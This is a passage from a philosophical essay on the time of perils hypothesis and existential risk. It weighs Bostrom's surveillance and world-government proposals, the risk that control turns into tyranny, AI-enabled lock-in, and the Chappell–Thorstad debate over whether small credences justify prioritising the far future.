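Bostrom makes the best-known case for achieving such safety through control. His vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological progress will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless humanity leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, governments cannot reliably stop every dangerous act by individuals, no institution can reliably settle the most serious conflicts between countries, and people's motives vary widely. Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

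Bostrom imagines that physicists in the 1930s had found a way to set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. In that case, governments could not have kept the secret for long or removed the materials from ordinary life. Bostrom thinks humanity was lucky that a nuclear weapon actually needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult to produce.

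Other dangers might come from an arms race in which whoever strikes first wins, a profitable activity that does enormous damage when many people take it up, or an experiment with an unexpected effect. Bostrom defines "devastation" as an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's people or a halving of the world's output for more than a decade. Humanity could recover from many such events, so his hypothesis could be true even if existential risk were low.

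If destruction became easy for individuals, governments would need to intercept almost everyone who tried it. Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones. AI systems interpret the recordings as they arrive and alert officers to anything suspicious. At about $140 per person per year, the system would cost less than 1% of the world's output.

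In the earlier example, with 10,000 potential attackers among ten billion people, such a society could miss only one attempt in 100 million. If it also wrongly identified one innocent person in 10,000 as an attacker, it would accuse a million innocent people, or a hundred for each real attacker. Bostrom thinks the public might well support imprisoning innocent people in that ratio if easily made nuclear weapons had already destroyed a few great cities.

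Changing people's motives would help much less. Bostrom suggests that halving the apocalyptic residual might reduce the risk from easily used weapons by only 5% or 10%. We do not know whether devastating civilisation would take one person from this group or many thousands. Suppose the number needed is equally likely to fall anywhere on a logarithmic scale spanning three to six orders of magnitude. Halving the number of potential attackers moves only 0.3 orders of magnitude along that scale, which is 5% to 10% of its length. By comparison, lowering the risk from 20% to 0.01% requires a 2,000-fold reduction.

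In principle, the system could leave most of life alone. Bostrom's argument supports suppressing only those acts that nearly everyone strongly condemns, so people could still vote, trade, worship and do research as they chose. But the cameras would have to record everything to find the few acts the system was meant to stop. Bostrom acknowledges that people who know they are being recorded might become more guarded and conventional, and that people with unpopular beliefs could no longer protect themselves by staying anonymous.

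Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, is sceptical that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way, and warns against relying too heavily on governance. This disagreement matters a great deal because such surveillance would certainly have drawbacks, while the danger it addresses may never appear.

### One government for the world

Policing individuals does not stop governments from fighting each other. It could even make wars worse, because the bloodiest wars, Bostrom observes, have depended on states that were good at taxing and conscripting their citizens. He therefore argues that general protection also requires an authority able to resolve the most dangerous conflicts between countries. This authority could leave trade, culture and most laws to member countries, but it would have to prevent arms races and wars between great powers.

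Jebari and Adler (2025) turn this into an argument for the time of perils hypothesis in *The Time of Perils and a World System of Governance*, a working paper from the Institute for Futures Studies in Sweden. They use "world system of governance" to mean global institutions and norms that can settle disputes, build trust and reduce military competition between great powers. They examine three leading theories of international relations: realism, which stresses power; liberalism, which stresses institutions and cooperation; and constructivism, which stresses shared ideas and identities. They conclude that humanity will probably come under such a system if it does not die out first, and that the system would significantly reduce extinction risk.

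One strength of the argument is that it does not depend on a single theory of politics. But the results of the models also depend on how soon the system would arrive and how much it would reduce the risk. If it came after ten perilous centuries instead of two, cutting this century's risk by a tenth would be worth 27v instead of 160v, even if the later risk were 0.01%. If it arrived after two centuries but removed only nine tenths of the risk, 2% would remain and the cut would be worth 0.8v.

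The system would also have to last. If each collapse of a world government brought back a century with a 20% risk, the government could collapse at most about once every 2,000 centuries, even if it prevented every danger while it existed. No government has lasted nearly that long.

### Lock-in

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-In* that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the work people now do, could make institutions last that long. Institutions usually change because leaders die, their successors want different things, or the people who carry out orders stop obeying. AI systems need not age, and an institution could store an exact description of its goals in many places and use the copies to correct errors. If it could also defeat rebels and outside enemies, it might pursue the same goals for millions or even trillions of years. Rethink Priorities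 drew on this work when discussing whether AI could keep the risk low.

The argument is about technical feasibility, so it does not show that people would build such an institution or choose good goals for it. Holden Karnofsky, who has argued that this century may be the most important in history, counts lock-in as a weak point of his own argument in *Weak point in "most important century"*, on the blog Cold Takes. He describes his discussion of societies lasting billions of years as "pretty hand-wavy" and notes that no in-depth technical report supports it.

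How much a society left to chance would depend on what it locked in. An institution that permanently banned a few weapons could leave people free to change nearly everything else, including their governments and moral beliefs, while one that permanently enforced a complete set of values would leave them very little to decide. Banning a few weapons is enough if they are the only serious danger, but it may not be if people keep discovering new dangers. Somebody would then have to extend the ban, and that power could grow into control over all research.

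### Safeguards that tolerate mistakes

People could have much more freedom if their safety did not depend on how they behaved. Some nuclear reactors are partly designed this way. After an accident, they rely on gravity and natural cooling for a set period, such as 72 hours, so they depend less on outside power and their operators. For a society, the equivalent might be buildings that filter viruses out of the air, or food supplies that would outlast a nuclear winter. A terrorist could still release a virus and a country could still start a war, but neither would end civilisation.

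Passive safeguards alone may not be enough. The designers of the AP600 reactor originally relied only on natural processes to clear radioactive material from the air inside its containment building after a severe accident. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission still required an active spray system because it gave the agency's staff more confidence, according to the brochure *New Reactors*.

The FAA also tells aircraft designers to assume that any single part will fail during a flight, however unlikely that is, and to make sure that no such failure is catastrophic. They can do this by adding backup systems, isolating parts from each other and limiting how far damage can spread.

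The same approach could leave a society a lot of room for error. Suppose that each century brings a hundred attacks or accidents that could end civilisation if nothing stopped them. Three independent safeguards protect against each one, and each safeguard fails one time in a hundred. All three fail together one time in a million, so the total risk is 0.01% per century. With only two safeguards, it would be about 1%.

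As with settlements on other planets, a shared weakness would undo most of this protection. If a single fault disabled all three safeguards in one in a thousand incidents, the risk would rise to about 10% per century. War, economic collapse or a clever attacker could cause such a fault.

A society where things often go wrong can therefore still meet the models' target, provided it can recover. Governments could fall, experiments could fail and whole countries could make terrible mistakes. Even worldwide disasters would fit within the allowance if they were rare and people nearly always recovered. If recovery failed one time in a hundred, for example, one such disaster about every hundred centuries would use up the whole allowance.

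Technology determines whether such safeguards are possible. Bostrom warns that destruction might remain easier than defence even with the most advanced technology, which would leave the world permanently vulnerable. He recommends delaying dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, so that protection arrives first. This could make the transition safer, but it cannot remove a danger for which no defence exists.

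New kinds of risk might also stop appearing. Ord suggests that there may be only a limited number of dangerous technologies to discover. If so, research could eventually proceed without any restrictions. But people would still know how to make the dangerous technologies already discovered, so they would need lasting protection against them.

### When the safeguard becomes the catastrophe

Control can itself lead to an existential catastrophe, such as a permanent tyranny or a serious moral error that nobody can ever correct. If either could happen in any century after the perils, its probability is part of the post-peril risk, r_l.

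Suppose a system of control lowers all the other risks to one in 100,000 per century but has a one in 1,000 chance per century of turning into a permanent tyranny. The total risk is then about 0.1% per century, ten times the allowance, and nearly all of it comes from the system. The future is worth about 989v, compared with 99,999v if there were no risk of tyranny.

Bostrom recognises this problem. He calls a world government a possible "single point of failure", since if a harmful ideology or special interest captured it, people might never get to try an alternative. The surveillance system could also be captured. People might have only days or hours to respond to a dangerous discovery, so they would have to build the system in advance and leave it on standby, and anyone who later seized power could switch it on. Bostrom calls this "turnkey totalitarianism".

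Finding trustworthy rulers would not be enough, because the features that make a good institution last would also protect a bad one. If a world government had a 1 in 2,000 chance of collapsing each century, a tyranny that was equally hard to remove would last 200,000 years on average. This is an inference from the model, but it applies to any arrangement that is safe only if it never loses power.

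A one-time risk of tyranny when people set up the system is a transition risk, so it does not count towards r_l. A 10% chance that the new order will be a permanent tyranny worth nothing would lower the expected value of the future by a tenth, from 9,999v to about 9,000v.

If the alternative is a 20% risk in every century forever, the future is worth only 4v. Disturbingly, these numbers imply that a system of control would be worth setting up even if it had a 99.9% chance of becoming a worthless tyranny, because the remaining 0.1% chance of a safe future is worth about 10v. If the tyranny were as bad as the safe future was good, the highest acceptable chance of tyranny would still be just under 50%.

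We should be very suspicious of anyone who uses this arithmetic to justify taking power. It relies on guesses about the distant future as if they were reliable, and it compares control only with permanent peril. If freer methods had a 90% chance of producing the same safety, control would be better only if its chance of producing a worthless tyranny were below about 10%. Bostrom thinks some extra risk of totalitarianism might be worth accepting for protection from easily used weapons, but he does not try to settle whether such surveillance or world government would be desirable overall.

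Political freedom can also make a society safer. People discover that a law or a moral belief is mistaken partly by arguing about it and seeing how others live without it. A government that suppresses experiments to prevent disasters makes its own errors harder to notice, and so more likely to become permanent.

### The long reflection

Ord proposes that humanity should first reach existential security and then enter a "long reflection", during which people think carefully about what kind of future would be best before they make irreversible choices. They would set out to achieve humanity's full potential only after this reflection.

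The order matters because reflection takes time. At a risk of 0.01% per century, humanity could spend a hundred centuries reflecting and face about a 1% chance of an existential catastrophe. At 1% per century, that chance would be about 63%.

It would be hard to keep every choice open for that long. Some groups might want to settle other stars, redesign their descendants or build AI systems with fixed goals before everyone else had made up their minds. One group could then decide the question for all the others unless some authority could stop it, and that authority would have many of the powers that make a permanent tyranny possible. People might also finish reflecting and agree on a mistake.

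One reply is to lock in as little as possible. People could permanently forbid only acts that would destroy humanity or take away later generations' power to choose. They would still have to decide which acts to ban, but they could let later generations revise the list.

Another is to divide the power to enforce it. Bostrom suggests requiring several independent parties to approve surveillance before it operates, and showing each official only the information needed for a particular decision. Suppose five bodies each have a 1% chance of being corrupt in a given century. If all five must agree, the chance that corrupt officials control the system is one in ten billion. But if each honest body also has a 1% chance of wrongly refusing permission in an emergency, there is about a 5% chance that the system will fail.

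Requiring only three of the five to agree works much better. The chance that at least three are corrupt is about one in 100,000, and so is the chance that at least three wrongly refuse in an emergency. Both figures could fit within the allowance if emergencies were rare. But they hold only if the five bodies fail independently, and an ideology that won over one might well win over the rest.

People could also make the institutions expire unless each generation renewed them. This would limit how long a tyranny could last if its rulers could not cancel the vote, but it would also let voters abandon a safeguard they still needed. Suppose they vote every 25 years and a lapse brings a century with a 20% risk. To keep the average risk within 0.01% per century, each vote could have at most about a one in 8,000 chance of ending the system by mistake. If other safeguards kept the risk after a lapse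 down to 0.2%, that chance could be as high as one in 80. Voters would then have a real choice, and they would probably survive long enough to correct a mistake.

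## What follows if the hypothesis is improbable or false?

To keep existential risk at or below 0.01% per century, a society would need safeguards that nobody has built and that would last longer than any institution has so far. We can reasonably doubt that humanity will achieve this. But expected value also depends on outcomes we think unlikely, so this doubt does not settle how much reducing the risk is worth.

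### A one per cent chance

In *Rule High Stakes In, Not Out*, the philosopher Richard Chappell (2025) argues that a hypothesis can be probably false and still supply most of an action's expected value. Even a 1% credence in a model can be enough if its stakes are extremely high. He is mainly responding to a working paper in which Thorstad called the time of perils hypothesis "probably false" and concluded that pessimism about existential risk may count against the importance of reducing it. Chappell later used the term "best model fallacy" for the mistake of calculating expected value from the most likely model alone.

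Suppose you give 1% credence to a version of the hypothesis in which the perilous period lasts two centuries and the risk then falls to one in 100 million per century, and 99% to a constant risk of 20% per century. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 1.6 million v if that version is true, and 0.1v if the risk is constant. The weighted average is about 16,000v, and almost all of it comes from the 1%. The hypothesis would contribute less than v only if your credence in it were below about one in 1.6 million.

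The table gives the weighted average for other credences and other levels of post-peril risk.

| Credence in the hypothesis | Post-peril risk of 0.01% | One in a million | One in 100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 16v | 1,600v | 160,000v |
| 1% | 1.7v | 160v | 16,000v |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.12v | 1.7v | 160v |
| 1 in a million | 0.1v | 0.12v | 1.7v |

A 1% credence in the hypothesis is therefore not always enough to make reducing existential risk astronomically valuable. If the risk falls only to 0.01% per century, the reduction is worth 1.7v, which is useful but not astronomical. The credence also has to be in a version of the hypothesis where the risk stays low. If one century in a hundred after the perils brought back a 20% risk, the same 1% credence would add only 0.08v, even if the risk in every other century were one in 100 million.

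The figure of 16,000v also assumes a generously long future. At a risk of one in 100 million per century, humanity would last ten billion years on average, which is longer than the Sun will last. If the future ended after a billion years, the cut in risk would be worth about 1,500v.

Chappell finds lasting safety far more credible than the promise of a "Pascalian mugger", a stranger who offers you an astronomical reward for your wallet. He gives such promises a vanishingly small credence rather than 1%. *Extinction risk and longtermism* suggests a probability of 5% or 10% that something will secure humanity's long-term survival, perhaps a benign superintelligence or the settlement of space. When asked why not 0.5% or 50%, its author called this a subjective judgement. Even Bernard's credence below 1% in the whole case for AI could leave the expected value very high.

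### Which credence is overconfident?

A reader of Chappell's post, tobycrisford, objected that a moderate credence in the hypothesis implies an extreme one about extinction risk in later centuries. In the reader's example, one person gives the hypothesis a probability of 10% and another gives it 10^-20, which sounds wildly overconfident. Both are then asked how likely humanity is to die out in the 50th century if it survives until then. The second person can give a moderate answer, such as one in 1,000, but the first has to give a tiny one.

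In the example above, humanity would probably not survive 22 centuries at a constant risk of 20% per century. If it did, people living then should raise their credence in the low-risk version from 1% to about 47%, and the risk they expect in the next century would fall from 20% to about 11%. After 42 centuries, their credence should be about 99% and the expected risk about 0.3%.

tobycrisford withdrew the objection two days later. For the future to have enormous expected value, the risk in the Nth century only has to fall roughly in proportion to 1/N, and that is not an overconfident forecast. After a million centuries of survival, it would be strange to expect a one in 1,000 chance of extinction in the next.

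### Tarsney's minimum credences

Tarsney had already examined the effects of this kind of uncertainty. The "epistemic challenge" in the paper's title is that the distant future may be so hard to predict that we cannot expect to improve it, however much is at stake. In Tarsney's models, saving humanity makes a difference only until some later event cancels it. A later catastrophe might destroy the civilisation that people saved, or another civilisation might have taken its place if they had failed. The value of saving humanity therefore depends on how often such events happen. Tarsney is fairly confident that the annual rate is below 1%, but sees no clear reason to rule out one as low as 10^-20.

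Tarsney therefore does not choose a best estimate, and also avoids inventing a complete probability distribution, since the answer would depend on guesses about its extremes. The paper instead proposes minimum credences, below which a person would be overconfident:

- one in 1,000 that humanity will settle space, if it survives the next thousand years;
- one in 1,000 that the cancelling events then happen at most once in a million years on average;
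- one in 100 that settlers travel at 80% of the speed of light or faster;
- one in a million that each star supports as much value as it would if people built computers around it to run happy simulated minds.

The first two possibilities have a joint probability of one in a million. If both hold, spending $1 million on existential risk does about 47 million times as much good as spending it on public health in poor countries. This combination alone therefore makes spending on existential risk about 47 times as good in expectation, even on Tarsney's very pessimistic assumption about what the money can achieve. With all four minimum credences, it is at least 160 billion times as good.

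Tarsney acknowledges that these credences are judgements. A reviewer of the paper suggested that the probability of the fast ships or the simulated minds might be as small as 10^-1000. Tarsney thought this was overconfident, because the technologies look feasible and people would have understandable reasons to use them.

Uncertainty favours the high-stakes view only when credence falls more slowly than value rises as we consider lower levels of post-peril risk. If later centuries are all worth v, each tenfold fall in that risk makes the future ten times as valuable. If you think each further tenfold fall is half as likely as the one before, the safest futures dominate the calculation, but they add almost nothing if you think each is a hundredth as likely.

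In *The scope of longtermism*, Thorstad calls the second pattern "rapid diminution" and thinks it is common. For example, if the long-term effects of an action follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of ten lives, the chance that it saves more than fifty is below one in a million. He cites historians and economists who look for very long-lasting effects of past events and find that most actions leave little trace. This is good evidence about ordinary reforms but much weaker evidence about extinction, because extinction is permanent.

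### Thorstad's reply

Thorstad answered Chappell in *Epistemics (Part 10)*, a December 2025 post on his blog, Reflective Altruism. He calls the appeal to small credences the "nontrivial probability gambit". In his view, people use it to avoid giving evidence for a claim that was implausible to begin with.

Thorstad points out that the strong versions of the hypothesis require a lot to be true. Existential risk must be 10% to 20% this century, fall by perhaps four or five orders of magnitude within a few centuries, and then stay low without exception for a million or a billion years. The largest estimates also assume rapid growth in population and welfare, and a low probability that the future goes badly. He does not think it obvious that all this together deserves a probability near 1%, or even near 10^-5 or 10^-15.

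Pessimists already accept the first of these claims, so their credence in the hypothesis depends on the other three. If each has a 20% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all three are true is 0.8%. For that figure to fall below one in 1.6 million, the average chance per claim would have to be under 0.9%. Someone could hold that view, but pointing out gaps in the arguments for safety isn't enough to justify it. The models also allow rare exceptions to the low risk.

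Thorstad argues more broadly that low probabilities are common. Countless detailed stories can be told about the distant future, and most are incompatible with one another, so most must have tiny probabilities. He invents a "time of carols", in which everyone in the future is tied up and forced to listen to Christmas carols forever, and says he would happily give it less than one chance in 10^100. On this view, nobody should start by giving such a story a 1% probability and then ask critics to refute it.

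The carols example also resembles an old objection to Pascal's wager, the argument that a small chance of infinite reward is reason enough to believe in God. The objection is that some other god might punish believers. Thorstad thinks we have to respond by arguing about which possibilities are more plausible, rather than by listing more possibilities on our own side.

### Carols, priors and the burden of proof

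Chappell accepted that a rival possibility with the opposite value could cancel the high stakes, and noted that his post had said so. But he denied that the time of carols is remotely as credible as the time of perils. He also complained that Thorstad had misread him, saying that he had used the 1% figure to illustrate how expected value works and had not tried to persuade anyone whose own credence was negligible.

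David Mathers, commenting on the Reflective Altruism post, was "far from sure" that Thorstad was wrong about the probability, but he thought the time of carols was a poor comparison. He argued that it is one very specific outcome, while risk could fall and stay low in many different ways. People have also given arguments that risk is high today, but nobody has argued for the time of carols. Most importantly, people want to survive and avoid disasters, and this desire could last for millions of years, whereas few people will ever want endless compulsory carols.

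This last reply is partly persuasive, because a widely shared aim makes an outcome more likely than a random entry on a list of possibilities. But people have wanted peace for thousands of years without getting it, so we cannot infer from the desire for safety whether the risk will fall to 1% or to one in 100 million.

Another commenter, TFD, objected that a single large positive term does not determine an expected value, because many moderate losses elsewhere could offset it. Chappell replied that a 1% chance of extremely high stakes is an important consideration in itself, though others might outweigh it. A lasting future could also be terrible, which would greatly change the value of the cut. If the lasting future in the 1% example has a 60% chance of being good and a 40% chance of being equally bad, the cut is worth about 3,200v instead of 16,000v. If the chances are equal, the lasting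 future contributes nothing to the cut's expected value.

Thorstad and Chappell disagree most about who bears the burden of proof. Thorstad thinks strong claims about the future start with a trivial probability, and that anyone who wants to raise it must supply the argument. Chappell replies that reasonable people have different starting points, and that Thorstad cannot treat his own as the default. Chappell finds Shulman's reasons for expecting lasting safety fairly plausible. He thinks the extreme claim is instead that interstellar settlement could not possibly happen within two thousand years, which he takes Thorstad to assume.

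Thorstad said he calls the arguments "inconclusive" to let readers decide how badly they fail, since his papers do not support a particular number. He added that nearly all of his academic readers are less confident than he is in the claims he criticises. Mathers suspected that most philosophers would make the weaker claim that they have no idea how plausible the hypothesis is beyond "definitely quite unlikely".

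That difference is crucial because "quite unlikely" might mean 1%, and a 1% credence in a strong version of the hypothesis is enough for Chappell's conclusion. He is right that neither "probably false" nor "inconclusive" refutes the astronomical value thesis, though the thesis then depends, as Thorstad rightly says, on a probability that somebody has to defend. The arguments from wealth, space and AI give the hypothesis far more support than the carols have, but they support a large fall in risk much better than a permanent fall to one in 100 million.

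### Running out of zeroes

Thorstad allows that the appeal to a small probability might work once, depending on the numbers, but denies that it can work repeatedly. In his strategy, which he calls "shedding zeroes", each objection removes some orders of magnitude from the estimated value of helping the distant future, until little advantage remains.

David Thorstad gave an example in a podcast interview, part of which a commenter reproduced in *Is There Actually a Standard or Convincing Response to David Thorstad's Criticisms* (Mathers, 2025). Suppose helping the distant future looks ten or fifteen orders of magnitude better than helping people now. Someone then concedes that the future population has only a one in 10^8 chance of being as large as the estimate assumes, which lowers the estimate by eight orders of magnitude. They also give the time of perils hypothesis a probability of one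 in 10^9, which lowers it by nine more. The two concessions together reduce the estimate by seventeen orders of magnitude, which is more than the original advantage.

The strategy is much less damaging if each concession is smaller. If each one multiplies the advantage by 1%, it would take seven to reduce an advantage of 10^15 to a factor of ten. The doubts may also overlap, as Bernard's premises do. For example, if a world stays safe for a million years, people in it can probably also settle other stars.

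Some assumptions can fail without reducing the value to zero. Suppose growth would make the future a million times as valuable, and you give that growth a 1% chance. The expected value is a hundred times lower than the most optimistic figure, but still about 10,000 times higher than the figure without growth. If you cut the chance of growth to one in a trillion, the expected value falls to about the no-growth figure, which is the lowest it can go.

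### When is a probability too small to count?

Some philosophers reject "fanaticism", their term for letting tiny probabilities of enormous payoffs decide what we do. Anyone who ignores small probabilities needs a threshold below which to ignore them. Thorstad mentions three: about one in 100,000, from the Marquis de Condorcet; one in a million, from the mathematician Émile Borel; and one in two quadrillion, from the philosopher Bradley Monton.

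Chappell's argument does not have to be fanatical. With 1% credence in the hypothesis, cutting this century's risk by a tenth raises humanity's chance of reaching lasting safety by about one in 6,000, which is above the thresholds of Condorcet, Borel and Monton. With a credence of one in 1.6 million, the increase would be one in 100 million, which is small enough for Condorcet and Borel to ignore but still above Monton's threshold.

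Individual donors face much smaller probabilities. The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, whom Thorstad quotes, suggest that $1 billion of careful spending has at least a one in 100,000 chance of preventing an existential catastrophe from AI. They compare this with the one in a million risk of dying while cycling 35 miles, and nobody thinks it fanatical to wear a helmet to reduce that risk.

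If the effect is proportional to spending, a gift of $1,000 has one chance in 100 billion of preventing the catastrophe. With 1% credence in the time of perils, it has about one chance in ten trillion of securing a very long future. That is still above Monton's threshold, but it would fall below if the other assumptions in doubt had less than a one in 200 chance of all being true. For the whole $1 billion, the chance of those assumptions all being true would have to be below one in 200 million. Thorstad accepts that the case looks less fanatical when people consider their efforts together, but he expects the doubts about facts and moral theory to accumulate.

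Tarsney suggests measuring how much a choice depends on improbable outcomes by removing the best and worst outcomes of each option, a little at a time, until a different option comes out best. The measure is the total probability removed. On pessimistic assumptions, the advantage of reducing existential risk might depend on outcomes with a total probability of 10^-18 or less. If space settlement, low long-run risk and the other favourable conditions are each more likely than not, and $1 million reduces the risk far more than the pessimistic case assumes, the figure might be 10^-8 or more. Tarsney concludes that the case for reducing existential risk is robust for people who simply maximise expected value, but that others have reasonable grounds for worry.

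In a passage that Thorstad quotes, Bentham's Bulldog takes the argument to its extreme, suggesting that any chance of creating infinitely many happy minds makes the expected number infinite. This proves too much, because any action with some chance of contributing to that outcome would then also have infinite expected value. *High risk, low reward* adds that people can reach only a finite region of space, and that philosophers have not agreed on how to make decisions when values are infinite.

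### What cutting the risk is worth to people alive now

If the hypothesis is false and the risk stays at 20% forever, an existential catastrophe could still kill everyone alive. Preventing that would be worth a great deal even if later generations didn't count.

Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, make this case for governments. They think the usual longtermist argument "overshoots", because it implies that people should reduce existential risk even if doing so requires extreme sacrifices from the present generation. In the earlier example, where cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 16,000v, cutting it by a ten-thousandth is worth 16v. That would justify giving up everything good about the present century, as long as humanity survived it. They argue that a democratic government cannot base its policy on such reasoning.

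In Shulman and Thornley's view, the case for reducing existential risk does not depend on the hypothesis. Governments already use cost-benefit analysis to decide how much to spend on preventing deaths, and Shulman and Thornley argue that the same standard supports spending much more on reducing the risks from nuclear war, pandemics and AI. Governments could also add whatever their citizens were willing to pay for the sake of future generations.

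They estimate that spending $400 billion over a decade would lower the risk by a tenth of a percentage point. If the United States paid the full amount and the catastrophe would otherwise kill everyone, the programme would save about 340,000 American lives in expectation, at a cost of roughly $1.2 million each. US agencies typically value preventing one death at more than $10 million, so the programme would easily pass a cost-benefit test that counted only American lives.

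A philanthropist who can help anyone in the world has a harder choice. The table compares the cost of each year of life saved under that estimate and under a more optimistic one by Benjamin Todd, which Tarsney cites. It assumes that the eight billion people alive now have about 40 years left on average.

| Estimate | Counting only people alive now | Counting later generations, with a constant 20% risk |
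|---|---|---|
| $400 billion lowers the risk by 0.1 percentage points | $1,250 | $80 |
| $100 billion lowers the risk by 1 percentage point | $31 | $2 |

On Tarsney's figures, the best global health programmes cost about $100 for each year of life they save. Compared with them, reducing existential risk might be anything from twelve times worse to fifty times better, even if the time of perils never ends. The result depends mainly on how much the money can achieve, and neither estimate of that rests on much evidence.

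Thorstad's conclusion is consistent with these figures. In *High risk, low reward* he writes that reducing existential risk could still be "quite valuable", and that some measures may be worth their cost for the sake of people alive today. He has some sympathy with Ord's complaint that the world spends more on ice cream than on preventing its own destruction. But he rejects the claim that reducing existential risk is astronomically more important than everything else.

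### What would be left of longtermism?

Greaves and MacAskill defend axiological strong longtermism, the view that in the most important decisions people face today, the best options are close to the best for the far future and do much more good there than in the near future. Reducing existential risk is the standard example of such an option. If the risk is high and will stay high, this example no longer gives the view much support.

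Other ways of helping the distant future would lose value too. Cutting this century's risk from 20% to 18% makes humanity 2.5% more likely to reach each later century, so it is worth as much as making every century 2.5% better, whether or not the time of perils ends. If it does not end and the risk stays at 20%, the whole future is worth only 4v, and the cut and the lasting improvement are each worth 0.1v. Longtermists therefore cannot avoid this problem by working on better institutions or values instead of survival. Improvements that help only the present century do not lose value in this way. At the same risk, making this century 12.5% better is also worth 0.1v.

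Thorstad sees this as half of a dilemma for longtermists. If they are optimistic about the future, it may go well without them, and they will struggle to find ways to improve it. If they are pessimistic, there is less future to protect. Chappell replies that we do not know which outlook is right and should give some weight to possibilities in between, where humanity is in real danger but could have a long future if it escapes.

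Thorstad thinks longtermism is true in some cases. His example is the Space Guard Survey, which has found roughly 95% of the near-Earth asteroids more than a kilometre wide. The US Congress paid about $70 million for it. An asteroid of that size hits the Earth about once every 600,000 years. Thorstad assumes that an undetected impact would have a one in a million chance of causing extinction, and that the future will contain at least 10^13 people. He estimates that the survey cost about $7 for each life saved.

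That figure appears to leave out the low probability of an impact. Including it raises the cost to about $42,000 per life, well above the few thousand dollars the best health charities need to save one. The survey still looks excellent on larger estimates of the future population. But if the risk from all causes stays at 20% per century, preventing extinction saves only about 50 billion future lives on average, and the cost rises to more than $8 million per life. The survey might then be worth funding because it helps protect people now and in the near future from impacts that would not cause extinction.

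In the discussion that Mathers began, the economist Philip Trammell argued that one such example is enough to make longtermism very broad. Any donor can give to asteroid monitoring, so if a dollar spent there does more long-term good than the best health charity would do with it in the short term, longtermism is true of every donation. The commenter David T replied that the example is weaker if AI poses a large risk in the next few decades, because watching for asteroids would then protect a much shorter future. This is Thorstad's point about pessimism, applied to the example that longtermists chose because it was the least speculative.

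### How much would morality demand?

Consequentialism, the view that we should do whatever has the best consequences, has long faced the objection that it is too demanding. It seems to require people in rich countries to give away most of their savings to help the poor. The objection is stronger if the far future outweighs everything else, because people should then spend those savings on reducing existential risk when the risk is high, and invest them for later generations when it is low. They would also have to neglect poverty and racial injustice, which many people think would be wrong even if the motive were generous.

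*High risk, low reward* argues that a permanently high risk removes much of this extra demand. Protecting the future is worth less because the future is shorter, as is saving for later generations, who may never exist. Consequentialists could then direct more of their resources to people alive now. The original objection remains, since a person who could save a life for a few thousand dollars would still have to give up a great deal.

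The extra demand returns, however, for anyone who maximises expected value and gives the time of perils even a small credence. With a 1% credence in the strong version, protecting the future would still take priority over nearly everything else. Greaves and MacAskill use a "stakes-sensitivity" argument to show that such priorities are duties. They argue that we ought to choose an option close to the best when the stakes are very high, the personal cost is comparatively small and no serious moral rule forbids it. Thorstad observes that this argument works only if the long-term option is much better than the alternatives. Someone whose doubts about population, safety and moral theory have already removed most of the orders of magnitude from their estimate of that option's value might still have reason to prefer it, but could no longer use this argument to show that everyone has a duty to choose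 it.
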